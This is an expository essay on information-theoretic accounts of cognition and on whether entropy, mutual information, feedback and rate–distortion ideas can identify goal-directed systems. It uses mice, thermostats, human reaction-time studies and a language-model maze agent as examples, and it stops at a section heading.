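# Information-theoretic accounts of cognition and the identification of goal-directed systems

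## Entropy, mutual information and what counts as pursuing a goal

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures uncertainty and how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Engineers developed it in the 1940s for telegraph and telephone lines. Psychologists and neuroscientists soon applied it to brains, and later theories have described perception as coding, cognition as prediction and action as a way of controlling the environment, all under limits measured in bits.

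Some researchers have also tried to use the same mathematics to identify goal-directed systems. A working definition is that a goal-directed system tends to bring about a certain outcome, and would change its behaviour to keep doing so if circumstances changed. A mouse that runs to cheese wherever the cheese is seems to qualify, and a rock does not. If some number of bits marked the difference, researchers could measure it in systems about which nobody has firm intuitions. How far that can work depends on what entropy and mutual information measure.

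### The basic quantities

The field starts with an article by Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated a message as one item selected from a set of possible messages, and looked for a measure of how uncertain the selection is. The measure is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable X:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

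The sum runs over all values x, each with probability p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Entropy is also the lower limit on the average length of a binary code. Shannon gave the example of a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which has an entropy of 1.75 bits. He coded the letters as 0, 10, 110 and 111, giving shorter codes to more frequent letters. The average is exactly 1.75 binary digits per letter, the lowest possible for this source. Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

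Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y:

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(x|y)

Mutual information is the difference that knowing Y makes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Shannon motivated this subtraction with a noisy line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and garbles one in a hundred. The rate of transmission is 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong and would need another 81 bits a second to find out. If the noise is so heavy that what arrives is independent of what was sent, the rate is zero, even though half the digits are still right by chance, as they would be if the receiver flipped a coin for each one.

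The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra code length that one pays for describing data from a distribution p with a code built for another distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

Mutual information is a special case of it, the price of coding X and Y as though they were independent when they are not. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between input X and output Y that any choice of input distribution achieves:

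C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

A channel's capacity depends only on the channel, whereas the mutual information between its input and output also depends on what is sent through it. In Shannon's simplest case, a teletype with 32 symbols can carry five bits per symbol, even if its operator never sends that much.

Transfer entropy came half a century later. The physicist Thomas Schreiber wanted a measure for processes that unfold in time, and mutual information has no direction. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, therefore measured how much the past of one process improves prediction of another beyond what that other's own past gives. In the simplest case, with one step of memory, this is:

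T(X→Y) = H(Yₜ₊₁|Yₜ) − H(Yₜ₊₁|Yₜ, Xₜ)

As *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) points out, transfer entropy is a mutual information between the current state of X and the next state of Y, conditional on the current state of Y. Schreiber showed why the conditioning matters using a simulated row of coupled units that had settled into a regular alternation. Any two neighbours shared 1 bit of mutual information, since the state of one fixed the state of the other, but no new information was passing between them, and the transfer entropy was zero.

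### A mouse at 80%

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of a small grid, sees cheese to its left or right with equal probability, and moves left or right. The side the cheese is on is the cue S, and the mouse's move is the action A. Suppose the move matches the cue 80% of the time.

Before an observer sees the mouse move, the uncertainty about the cue is H(S) = 1 bit. After seeing the mouse go left, the observer gives the left side a probability of 0.8, and the remaining uncertainty is −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.722 bits. So I(S;A) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. The KL divergence gives the same figure, because someone who knows the cue but codes the mouse's moves as if they were fair coin tosses uses 0.278 more bits per move than necessary.

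| Moves that match the cue | Remaining uncertainty H(S\|A) | Mutual information I(S;A) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 80% | 0.722 bits | 0.278 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 20% | 0.722 bits | 0.278 bits |
| 0% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The mouse in the last row always runs away from the cheese, yet its movements carry a full bit of information about where the cheese is, exactly as much as those of a mouse that always reaches it. An observer who knows either mouse's habit can infer the cheese's location from its movements without error. Mutual information measures only how much the movements reveal about the location, so it doesn't depend on whether the mouse eats.

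Success can also come without any mutual information between cue and action. If the cheese is always on the left and the mouse always goes left, the mouse eats every time, but the cue has no entropy, so I(S;A) = 0. If the mouse still goes to the correct side 80% of the time, whichever side that is, but the cheese is now on the left nine times in ten, the mutual information drops from 0.278 to about 0.105 bits. The mouse's capacity as a channel from cue to action stays at 0.278 bits, because capacity is the maximum mutual information over all cue probabilities, and here that maximum occurs when the two sides are equally likely.

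### What Shannon left out

Shannon noted on his first page that messages often refer to things, but he set meaning aside because these "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". A correlation can exist without meaning anything to the system that carries it. For example, the number of rings in a tree correlates with its age whether or not anyone counts them.

Information theory also ignores value. A wrong digit in a birthday greeting and a wrong digit in a doctor's prescription count as the same number of bits. *Information Theory for Agents in Artificial Intelligence, Psychology, and Economics* quotes at length the psychologist Duncan Luce, who thought information theory had disappointed his field mainly because its elements of choice are "absolutely neutral" and therefore interchangeable. To a mouse, however, cheese and no cheese are not interchangeable.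 Luce also passed on a recollection that Shannon, in a private conversation in 1961, called applications outside communication theory suspect.

The third omission is causation, which has proved the hardest to repair. Mutual information is symmetric, I(X;Y) = I(Y;X), so its value is the same whether the cue drives the action, the action drives the cue, or something else drives both. Transfer entropy improves on this by taking account of order in time, but it still does not establish causation. Schreiber applied it to the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with apnoea and found more transfer from heart to breath than the reverse, but noted that both signals might be responding to a common outside trigger.

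In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) give an artificial example in which X and Y are independent coin flips and a third process, Z, is 1 whenever exactly one of them was 1 a step earlier. X and Y together determine Z, yet the transfer entropy from each to Z is zero, because neither coin alone helps predict Z. In a companion example, transfer entropy overstates one process's contribution as a whole bit when that bit depends on two processes jointly. James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty and object only to reading it as a flow. Establishing a cause generally requires an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside and seeing what else changes.

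Shannon and Weaver (1949), in *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, divided the problems of communication into three levels: how accurately symbols are transmitted, how precisely they convey the intended meaning, and how effectively they change the receiver's conduct in the desired way. Shannon's mathematics applies primarily to the first level, while purpose belongs to the third. Recent theory often still does not address purpose. For example, Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, work out the statistics of agents that build predictive models of their surroundings, but assume for now that these agents only observe, without acting.

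### Purpose as negative feedback

Even so, a group of scientists in the same decade hoped to describe purpose in the language of signals. They called their field cybernetics, and its best-known book, *Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), was subtitled *Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine*. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the field's founding statement, made five years earlier, grew out of the wartime attempt of the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they generalised from gunnery to behaviour in general.

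*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies behaviour by a series of divisions, the first of which separates passive from active behaviour. In passive behaviour, such as that of a thrown object, all the energy comes from the immediate input. In active behaviour, the object itself supplies energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argue that not all machines are purposeful in this sense. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement is not directed to any final condition. A gun can be fired at random, so pursuing a goal is not intrinsic to how it works, as it is for a target-seeking torpedo.

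They explain how purpose works by negative feedback. The error between the object's position and the goal controls what the object does next, and signals from the goal restrain outputs that would otherwise overshoot. Since the error signal comes before the correction, they could rehabilitate teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, without supposing that a later event causes an earlier one. They write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, but they also allow purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for any signal to correct on the way.

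The 1943 essay contains no measure of information, but the feedback loop connects its account of purpose to information. According to *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, the insight was that information went round the circuit and considerations of energy were immaterial. A system that corrects its errors must have some signal that varies with the error, and Shannon's quantities measure how closely the two vary together. So on a feedback account, pursuing a goal requires information, at least when the goal moves or disturbances threaten it.

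Mutual information is not sufficient for pursuing a goal, as the mouse that flees the cheese showed. If a thermostat's wiring is reversed, the heater comes on when the room is warm and goes off when it is cold. Over the same range of temperatures, the mutual information between temperature and heater is unchanged, but the feedback is now positive and the room moves further from the set temperature. The cyberneticists' account requires negative feedback, which mutual information cannot distinguish from positive feedback.

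### Five test cases

A rock lying on the ground clearly doesn't pursue a goal. It brings about nothing in particular, and if someone moves it, it stays where they put it. Yet if the rock is equally likely to lie in any of eight places, its position now carries three full bits of information about its position an hour from now, so large amounts of information are not evidence of purpose.

A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is a harder case. It ends at the same spot wherever on the side it is released, so it meets half of the working definition. It also passes the mouse's test, because it rolls right when released on the left and left when released on the right, which gives a full bit of mutual information between position and movement. Still, few people would say that the ball is trying to reach the bottom. One reason to deny it is that a small ridge stops the ball for good, even when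 there is a way round. Another is that the ball is passive on the scheme of Rosenblueth and colleagues, since it runs on the energy that somebody spent lifting it. This second reason depends on energy, which the cyberneticists would soon call irrelevant.

Intuitions differ about whether a thermostat with its heater pursues a goal. It holds a room near a set temperature and runs the heater for longer if someone opens a window, so it satisfies the working definition better than the ball does. Those who resist calling this a goal usually say that the goal belongs to whoever set the dial. A bacterium swimming up a food gradient does nothing more elaborate, and Rosenblueth and colleagues said much the same of the amoeba, which follows a source without anticipating where the source will go. But nobody set a target for the bacterium, and it starves if it fails, so most people are readier to grant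 it a goal, even if they hesitate to say that it wants anything.

The mouse that chooses between left and right to get cheese is the clear example of a system pursuing a goal. People readily say that it wants the cheese and has noticed where the cheese is. In the experiment itself, however, its behaviour is just one binary choice that follows one binary cue, and a ball or a switch can do the same. People's confidence must come from what they know about mice outside the experiment.

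### Whether, which and how well

Much confusion about such cases comes from failing to distinguish three questions: whether a system has a goal, which goal it has, and how competently it pursues that goal. MacDermott and colleagues separate the first two by contrasting their work with inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer from behaviour which goal a system is optimising. They ask instead to what extent a system can be seen as optimising a goal at all. They also allow for every level of competence, so a system can count as goal-directed without performing perfectly.

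The mouse that always goes the wrong way may be good at avoiding cheese or bad at finding it, since both descriptions fit the same moves. A mouse that goes the right way half the time is also hard to interpret. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the natural reading, that a mouse wandering at random seems uninterested in cheese, but a hungry mouse with a blocked nose would wander in the same way. Rosenblueth and colleagues gave a human example of someone who clearly has a goal but fails to achieve it. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement, tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, but his arm swings more and more widely until the water spills.

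A thermostat is a simple example of the difficulty of identifying which goal a system is pursuing. If someone puts a lamp beside its sensor, the room gets cold while the sensor reading stays at the set temperature. The thermostat could be pursuing a warm room badly or a sensor reading well. As long as the room temperature and the sensor reading agree, no observation of the thermostat can distinguish between these two goals.

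Experiments on artificial agents face the same problem. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate grid mazes to reach a marked square. Its moves became less accurate as the mazes grew larger and more cluttered, which looks like limited ability rather than a change of goal. In one version, the maze contained a key but no door to open. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of its runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards it. One could interpret this as a second, weaker goal or as a lapse in pursuing the first, and the moves alone are not enough to decide between them.

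### Evidence from behaviour and from structure

Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguished two kinds of evidence. The behaviouristic method examines an object's output and its relation to the input, ignoring what is inside. The functional method studies the object's internal organisation. They adopted the first because it applies to both machines and animals, so their definition of purpose rests on how an observer may interpret an object's behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later built on this idea, arguing that ascribing goals is justified when it helps to predict behaviour. But Rosenblueth and colleagues also held that the purpose of a voluntary act is "a physiological fact", because people choose to drink from a glass but do not choose which muscles to contract. This is a claim about internal processes, which observing inputs and outputs alone could not establish.

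Structural evidence varies in strength. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes evidence about what a model does, what information its internal states encode, and whether the model causally uses that information. It considers the last kind the strongest evidence for claims about cognition, and the rarest. Arghal and colleagues provide some evidence of the second kind. They trained small decoders on their agent's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the maze, with approximate positions for the agent and the goal. This shows mutual information between the activity and the maze, but it is open to the old objection that the agent might not use that information.

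Only an intervention can show whether a system uses the correlation between its surroundings and its behavior. For example, if an experimenter holds a thermostat's sensor at a fixed reading while the room cools, the heater no longer responds to the room. This shows that the correlation between temperature and heating ran through the sensor and that the thermostat used it. A ball in a bowl has no equivalent part that the experimenter could hold fixed.

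## Cognition as coding under limited capacity

Within a few years of Shannon's 1948 article, psychologists were treating a person in a laboratory as a channel, with the stimulus as input and the response as output. This added a limit on capacity, which is not part of entropy or mutual information themselves. If only so many bits can pass from stimulus to response, people will confuse some stimuli and respond late to others, so their errors and delays are evidence about the processing in between. A limit also makes goals relevant to which distinctions a system keeps, because it cannot keep them all.

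### Reaction times and judgements

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a survey of how fast people process information, describes an experiment that the psychologist William Hick published in 1952. His subjects watched between two and ten lamps that flashed in random order, and responded to each flash with the movement assigned to that lamp. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so going from two lamps to four added about as much time as going from four to eight. The logarithm of the number of equally likely lamps is their entropy, so each extra bit added a fixed amount of time. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment a year later with the choices measured in bits, and found that reaction time rose linearly at a rate of about 5 bits a second, or a fifth of a second for each doubling of the number of lamps.

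George Miller's essay *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) reviewed experiments on judgement, such as asking people which of several tones they had just heard. People made almost no mistakes with a handful of tones. As the number of tones grew, the mutual information between tone and answer levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying six tones perfectly. Miller interpreted this ceiling as a channel capacity. In tests of immediate memory, people can repeat back roughly seven items, whether digits or words, even though a word carries far more bits than a digit. Miller concluded that immediate memory is limited by the number of familiar units, which he called chunks, rather than by the number of bits.

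### Efficient coding

A system with limited capacity should use a code that wastes little of it. The psychologist Fred Attneave argued in 1954 that most of what reaches the eye is predictable from its surroundings. The colour of one patch of wall is a good guide to the colour of the next, and the unpredictable parts are mainly edges and corners. He suggested that perception strips out the predictable part. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), the physiologist Horace Barlow hypothesized that sensory nerve cells recode their input to reduce redundancy, so that a limited number of impulses conveys as much information as possible. This proposal, the efficient coding hypothesis, is one source of later theories that treat prediction as the brain's main task.

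The hypothesis has a precise consequence for a single neuron. Suppose a cell signals the brightness of a scene with four distinguishable levels of response. If the levels cover equal intervals of brightness, and brightness falls into those intervals with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the response has an entropy of 1.75 bits. Redrawing the boundaries so that each level occurs a quarter of the time raises the entropy to 2 bits, the most that four levels can carry. With many levels, the best response curve becomes the cumulative distribution of the input, which is steep where brightnesses are common and flat where they are rare.

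Simon Laughlin tested this in 1981 on the neurons in a fly's eye that receive signals directly from the light-sensitive cells. He measured how often different contrasts occur in natural scenes, derived the ideal response curve from those measurements, and found that it closely matched the responses he recorded from the neurons. The test was demanding because he could not adjust the predicted curve to fit the neurons. However, it covered only one type of neuron and one variable, and the simple derivation ignores that noise may be worse at some levels than at others.

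An efficient code of this kind is useful to a fly whatever the fly is trying to do. It treats all differences in brightness as equally worth reporting, so it is no evidence of a goal. The thermostat's code does reflect a goal. It compresses the temperature of a room into one bit, heater on or off. To transmit as much information as possible, it should switch at the median temperature, so that the heater runs half the time. A real thermostat switches at the set temperature, even if the room is warmer than that 99% of the time and most of the bit's capacity is therefore wasted. This makes sense only because the only errors that matter are those about whether the room is above or below the set temperature.

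### Ten bits a second

The best-known recent measurement of human capacity also depends on what counts as information. An expert typist copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. An estimate based on the number of keys would overstate the information in each keystroke, because English is predictable. Shannon estimated the entropy of English at about one bit per character, so Zheng and Meister put the typist's rate at 10 bits a second. Typists do rely on this predictability, since they slow down sharply when they copy random letters.

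Zheng and Meister found similar rates in tasks where finger speed could not be the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a recent record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, so he took in roughly 11.8 bits a second. One memory champion memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, a rate of 4.9 bits a second. Another memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits a second.

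These rates are far below what the senses can deliver. Zheng and Meister estimate that one colour-sensitive cell in the human eye can transmit 270 bits a second, and that the six million in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. Behaviour uses about one bit in every hundred million. The same gap seems to exist in flies. Zheng and Meister calculated a rate of 0.62 bits a second from published recordings of the turning force that a tethered fly produces when its visual surroundings rotate. A single neuron in the fly's visual system transmits about a hundred times as much about that kind of stimulus. They caution that the recordings cover only one dimension of flight.

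Neuroscientists outside the study have mostly accepted the estimate for deliberate tasks. Anthony Zador told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a built-in speed limit. Britton Sauerbrei, in The New York Times (2024), called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. But he objected that it leaves out the signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble, and said including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate".

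Zheng and Meister answer a related objection, that the brain absorbs far more from its surroundings than people can report. They consider kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual wiring adapted to the stripes. Even if the kittens learned the new range of orientations perfectly, about 40 degrees instead of 180, they acquired only log₂(180/40), or roughly 2 bits. This is a good reply about slow learning of that sort, but it does not address Sauerbrei's point, because a person keeping her balance constantly responds to new information.

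The figure of 10 bits a second also varies by task. The rates in Zheng and Meister's table range from 4.9 bits a second for memorising digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, with 39 for speech. Part of this variation comes from what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives the rate of speech as about 39 bits a second if one counts sounds and about 13 if one counts words. These differences are small compared with the hundred-million-fold gap that Zheng and Meister most want to explain, but they show that the rate depends on how the task is described as well as on the person.

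Zheng and Meister point out that the entropy of someone's movements grows without limit as one measures them more finely, in microns rather than centimetres, so which differences count depends on the task. In typing, striking a different key changes the text, but striking the same key in 92 milliseconds instead of 91 does not, so the difference in timing is noise. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) also counts only distinctions that change the outcome of the task. Zheng and Meister leave out activities such as dancing, which have no clear criterion of success, because their information rate would be hard to define. One therefore can't discover what a person is trying to do by measuring bits per second, because the measurement requires already knowing the task.

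The cause of the limit is also unknown. Zheng and Meister point to a realistic simulation of simple decision-making that needs only 2,000 neurons, so hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. They speculate that early nervous systems evolved to steer animals along odour gradients, where an animal is in one place and can make only one movement at a time, and that thought is serial because it evolved from these systems. This would explain why a serial design was good enough, but not what prevents a brain with neurons to spare from pursuing several lines of thought at once.

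### Rate–distortion theory

Shannon had already supplied the mathematics for deciding which information to keep. He introduced it in his 1948 article and developed it in 1959. Suppose that a system must represent X by an approximation Y. A distortion function d(x,y) assigns a cost to having y when the truth is x. The rate–distortion function is the smallest amount of information that keeps the average cost at or below some level D:

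R(D) = min I(X;Y), over all codes p(y|x) whose average distortion is at most D

R(D) is the amount of information a system needs to do a task to standard D, so a system with capacity C can meet that standard only if R(D) is no greater than C.

The simplest case is the mouse from the previous section, whose cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Distortion is 1 for a wrong move and 0 for a correct one, so the average distortion D is the proportion of wrong moves. For D up to one half, the formula becomes R(D) = 1 − H(D), where H(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. A mouse that is correct 80% of the time needs at least 0.278 bits per move. We calculated earlier that its moves carry exactly this much, so it is using its information as well as possible.

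The same improvement in accuracy requires more information when accuracy is already high. Going from 50% to 65% requires 0.066 bits, while going from 80% to 95% requires 0.436 bits. Going from 50% to 95% requires 0.714 bits in total, and reaching 100% requires another 0.286.

The best code here depends on the distortion function, which sets the penalty for each error. If the cheese on the left were ten times as large, or a cat sat on the right whenever the cheese was elsewhere, the best code would favour some errors over others. This answers part of Luce's complaint about interchangeable elements of choice, but whoever sets up the problem has to supply the penalties, because the mathematics does not generate them.

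### The compressed policy

To apply the theory to action, one replaces distortion with utility and the approximation with an act. A policy p(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. It draws on information about the situation only to the extent that S and A share mutual information, which Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, call policy complexity. The agent then looks for the policy that maximises

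E[U(S,A)] − I(S;A)/β

E[U(S,A)] is the average utility, and 1/β is the price of information in units of utility. When β is large, information is cheap.

The solution takes two steps. First, hold the overall frequencies of the actions, p(a), fixed. The mutual information is then the average KL divergence between what the agent does in each situation and what it does overall, so the agent pays for departing from its usual behaviour. Balancing that payment against utility in each situation gives

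p(a|s) = p(a) exp(βU(s,a)) / Z(s)

Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities for situation s add up to one. Second, p(a) has to equal how often this policy chooses a, averaged over situations. Alternating between the two steps leads to the best policy. Because of the exponential, β here applies to information measured in nats.

For the mouse, we can assign a utility of 1 to a correct move and 0 to a wrong one. The two sides are equally likely, so p(a) is one half for each move, and the probability of a correct move is exp(β)/(1 + exp(β)).

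| Right moves | Information per move | β |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 0 |
| 65% | 0.066 bits | 0.62 |
| 80% | 0.278 bits | 1.39 |
| 95% | 0.714 bits | 2.94 |
| 100% | 1 bit | infinite |

A mouse that chooses correctly 80% of the time is therefore doing the best it can if β is 1.39. Raising its accuracy to 95% would bring in 0.15 more pieces of cheese per trial, on average, but at that value of β the extra information required counts as a loss of 0.22 pieces.

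The compressed policy includes the term p(a), whereas in the ordinary formula for noisy choice the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βU(s,a)) alone. Because of p(a), an agent with little capacity should lean towards whatever it does most often, even in situations where that is no better than something else. If cheese is on the left 90% of the time, for example, a mouse with a β of 1.39 should ignore the cue and always go left. It will eat 90% of the time without using any information from the cue.

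Lai and Gershman tested for this lean in 200 people recruited online. Each person learned which of three keys to press for each of three images and earned points for correct responses. The most direct test compared two conditions. In one, each image had its own rewarded key. In the other, one key worked for all three images, and two of the images also had a second key that worked every time. For those two images, the shared key and the second key were equally good, so a person indifferent to information should have used them equally often.

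People preferred the shared key, with a small to moderate effect of 0.31 standard deviations for one image and 0.34 for the other. Policy complexity was also lower in this condition, by 0.20 standard deviations, and average reward was higher, by 0.89. The higher reward is weaker evidence than the preference between equally good keys, because a model with no penalty for information also predicts the higher reward but not the preference.

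In another task, one image came up 60% of the time instead of a third, and people's errors on the rarer images leaned towards the correct key for the common one, by 0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations. In a further task, Lai and Gershman cut the response time limit from two seconds to one. Policy complexity fell by half a standard deviation, and people pressed their most common key more often. They expected this because they suppose the brain reads an action out of a compressed code bit by bit, at a constant rate, so simpler policies take less time to carry out. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* makes the same connection between rate–distortion theory and the reaction times that Hick and Hyman measured.

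Compression fits the results better than the two rival models that Lai and Gershman simulated do, neither of which penalises complexity. But many versions of the compression model scored almost equally well on the usual statistical measure of fit, and they chose between these versions by checking which reproduced the general shape of the data. A simple habit of repeating familiar movements would also lead people to favour the shared key. Defenders of policy compression reasonably reply that an agent short of capacity ought to have such a habit, but this means that choices alone cannot show whether people are economising on bits.

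### Recovering the goal from the errors

Lai and Gershman knew what their subjects were after because they paid them for it. An observer of an unfamiliar system has no such advantage and would have to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and comparing two actions a and b in the same situation gives

β[U(s,a) − U(s,b)] = ln[p(a|s)/p(a)] − ln[p(b|s)/p(b)]

We can estimate every term on the right-hand side from behaviour. When the cheese is on the left, the right-hand side for the mouse that chooses correctly 80% of the time is ln(0.8/0.5) − ln(0.2/0.5), or 1.39, so the mouse prefers the side with the cheese. For the mouse that chooses correctly only 20% of the time, it is −1.39, so on this account that mouse prefers to avoid cheese. We can measure the strength of a preference only if the mouse makes some errors. If it never does, we can tell which side it prefers, but not how strongly,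 because the right-hand side is infinite.

Even when an agent makes many errors, its behaviour leaves much about its utility undetermined. Only the product of β and utility appears in the equation, so a mouse that badly wants cheese but has difficulty processing information behaves just like a mouse that mildly wants cheese and processes information easily. For the mouse that wanders at random, the product is zero, whether it is indifferent to cheese or has a blocked nose. Adding a constant to the utility of every action in one situation also leaves behaviour unchanged. The mouse could therefore be much happier on days when the cheese is on the left without this affecting its choices between left and right.

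When β is positive, the formula also excludes agents that do worse than chance at getting what they want. A mouse that usually goes the wrong way therefore always counts as avoiding cheese, even if it wants cheese and is bad at finding it.

The most serious difficulty is that the formula fits too easily. Take any policy that gives every action some chance in every situation, pick any positive β, and define

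U(s,a) = (1/β) ln[p(a|s)/p(a)]

Substituting this into the formula for the compressed policy returns the original policy, with Z(s) equal to one, so every such policy is optimal for some utility function. A ball that usually rolls towards the bottom of the bowl, but that a gust sometimes knocks the other way, has a utility function that favours the bottom. A thermostat with a relay that occasionally sticks has a utility function too. A system whose behaviour does not depend on its situation has a utility of zero everywhere. Finding a utility function that fits one body of behaviour is therefore no evidence that the system has a goal.

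To get evidence, the observer has to hold the supposed utility fixed, change something else, and see whether the formula still works. If the observer doubles the reward from one piece of cheese to two, and the mouse values two pieces exactly twice as much as one, its accuracy should rise from 80% to about 94%. Neuroscientists already run experiments like this. In *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, for example, mice turned a wheel to report whether a pattern was on the left or the right, and in some blocks of trials a correct response to one of the stimuli earned twice as much water.

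Another test is to put the cheese on the left 90% of the time. If the mouse trades cheese against information at the same rate as before, a mouse that used to be right 80% of the time should start going left every time. If its capacity is instead fixed at 0.278 bits, it should be able to reach about 97%. A mouse that still got each side right 80% of the time would use 0.105 bits and get less cheese than if it always went left. That would count against the idea that the mouse is maximising cheese under a limit on information, unless it hadn't noticed the new odds.

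These tests can show how well a particular utility function predicts behaviour across a range of conditions, and other researchers have built a measure of goal-directedness on a similar formula. The tests do not show that anything inside the mouse computes a utility. *Information Theory for Agents in Artificial Intelligence, Psychology, and Economics* stresses that economists infer utility functions from consistent choices, and that an agent with consistent choices only behaves as though it were maximising something. The economist Ken Binmore called it the "Causal Utility Fallacy" to believe that people choose one thing over another because its utility is greater. In his view, observers assign the greater utility because of the choice.

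### Doubts about coding

Shannon was an early critic of the wider programme. In *The Bandwagon*, a one-page editorial from 1956, he warned that information theory had become more fashionable than its achievements justified. He expected some of its ideas to prove useful in other fields, but insisted that researchers would have to show this by experiment. For instance, a theorem cannot establish whether a person behaves like an ideal decoder.

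By this standard, the record in psychology is mixed. *Whatever Happened to Information Theory in Psychology?* (Luce, 2003) reports that the linear relationship between uncertainty and reaction time, which had been the field's best result, soon developed what Luce called glitches. Donald Laming, who had written the most thorough information theory of reaction times in 1968, later said of it, "This idea does not work." He added that his published data might suggest otherwise, but further unpublished results showed that it was hopeless. These failures don't rule out a more modest use of the mathematics. As *Information Theory for Agents* also records, some psychologists held that the tools are useful for analysing data whether or not a human being is best described as a communication system. Lai and Gershman's account of compressed policies is more ambitious because it treats the limit on information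 as a cause of what people do, so it needs the kind of experimental support that Shannon asked for.

The neuroscientist Romain Brette (2018) attacks the idea of a neural code more directly in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, where he makes three objections. The first is that when researchers say a neuron encodes some property of a stimulus, the code depends on details of the experiment that the neuron's activity does not carry. Suppose a cell fires faster for brighter lamps when all the lamps are at the same distance. An experimenter can then infer brightness from the firing rate. If distance varies too, the same firing rate could mean a bright lamp far away or a dim one nearby, and the cell's activity does not indicate whether distance is fixed or varying.

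His second objection is that a code conveys information only to someone who already knows what its symbols stand for, whereas an animal has to build up its knowledge of the world from relations between what it senses and what it does. His third is that impulses are events at particular moments that act on other neurons in loops, while the coding picture arranges them in a causal line from stimulus to response. Laughlin's result that the response curve of the fly's cells matches the statistics of natural scenes holds whether or not these objections are right, but it does not establish whether the cells are sending the fly a message about contrast.

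Brette's article drew 27 published commentaries. In *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, Barack and Jaegle (2019) reply that he misdescribes the causal claims researchers make when they talk about coding. They argue that breaking a system into parts and asking what each part contributes is a coherent method and essential for building models of the brain. This is a fair defence of the method, but it leaves Brette's second objection largely standing, because researchers can discover what a part contributes without finding anything in the brain that reads its activity as a symbol. In *Neural coding*, his response to the commentaries, Brette (2019) pressed the question of whom the information is supposed to be for.

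In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience's methods on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip that ran early home computers and game consoles. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could compare their results with the correct answer. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled transistors one at a time, looked for transistors whose activity varied with screen brightness, and used statistical methods related to transfer entropy to trace which parts of the chip influenced which others.

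The analyses found plenty of structure but gave little understanding of how the chip works. Disabling certain transistors stopped Donkey Kong but left the other two games running, and a researcher who found the same pattern in a brain might conclude that the cells involved were specialized for that game. Those transistors carry out elementary operations that only Donkey Kong happened to need. Similarly, a transistor's activity can share information with the brightness of the screen without helping to produce the picture.

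One reply is that a microprocessor is a poor stand-in for a brain, because its parts are nearly all alike, engineers designed it to run any program, and three games are a very narrow sample of what it can do. Jonas and Kording accept that brains and chips differ, and a defender of neuroscience could add that researchers choose each experiment in light of the last one instead of applying a fixed list of techniques. Those differences might well make brains easier to analyse in some respects, but they do not explain why methods meant to reveal how a system works should mislead in the one case where anyone can check the results. The chip is a particularly awkward example for the search for goals, because the goals a game's characters appear to pursue depend on the program in memory, and the same transistors could run a different program.

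## Cognition as prediction: the free energy principle

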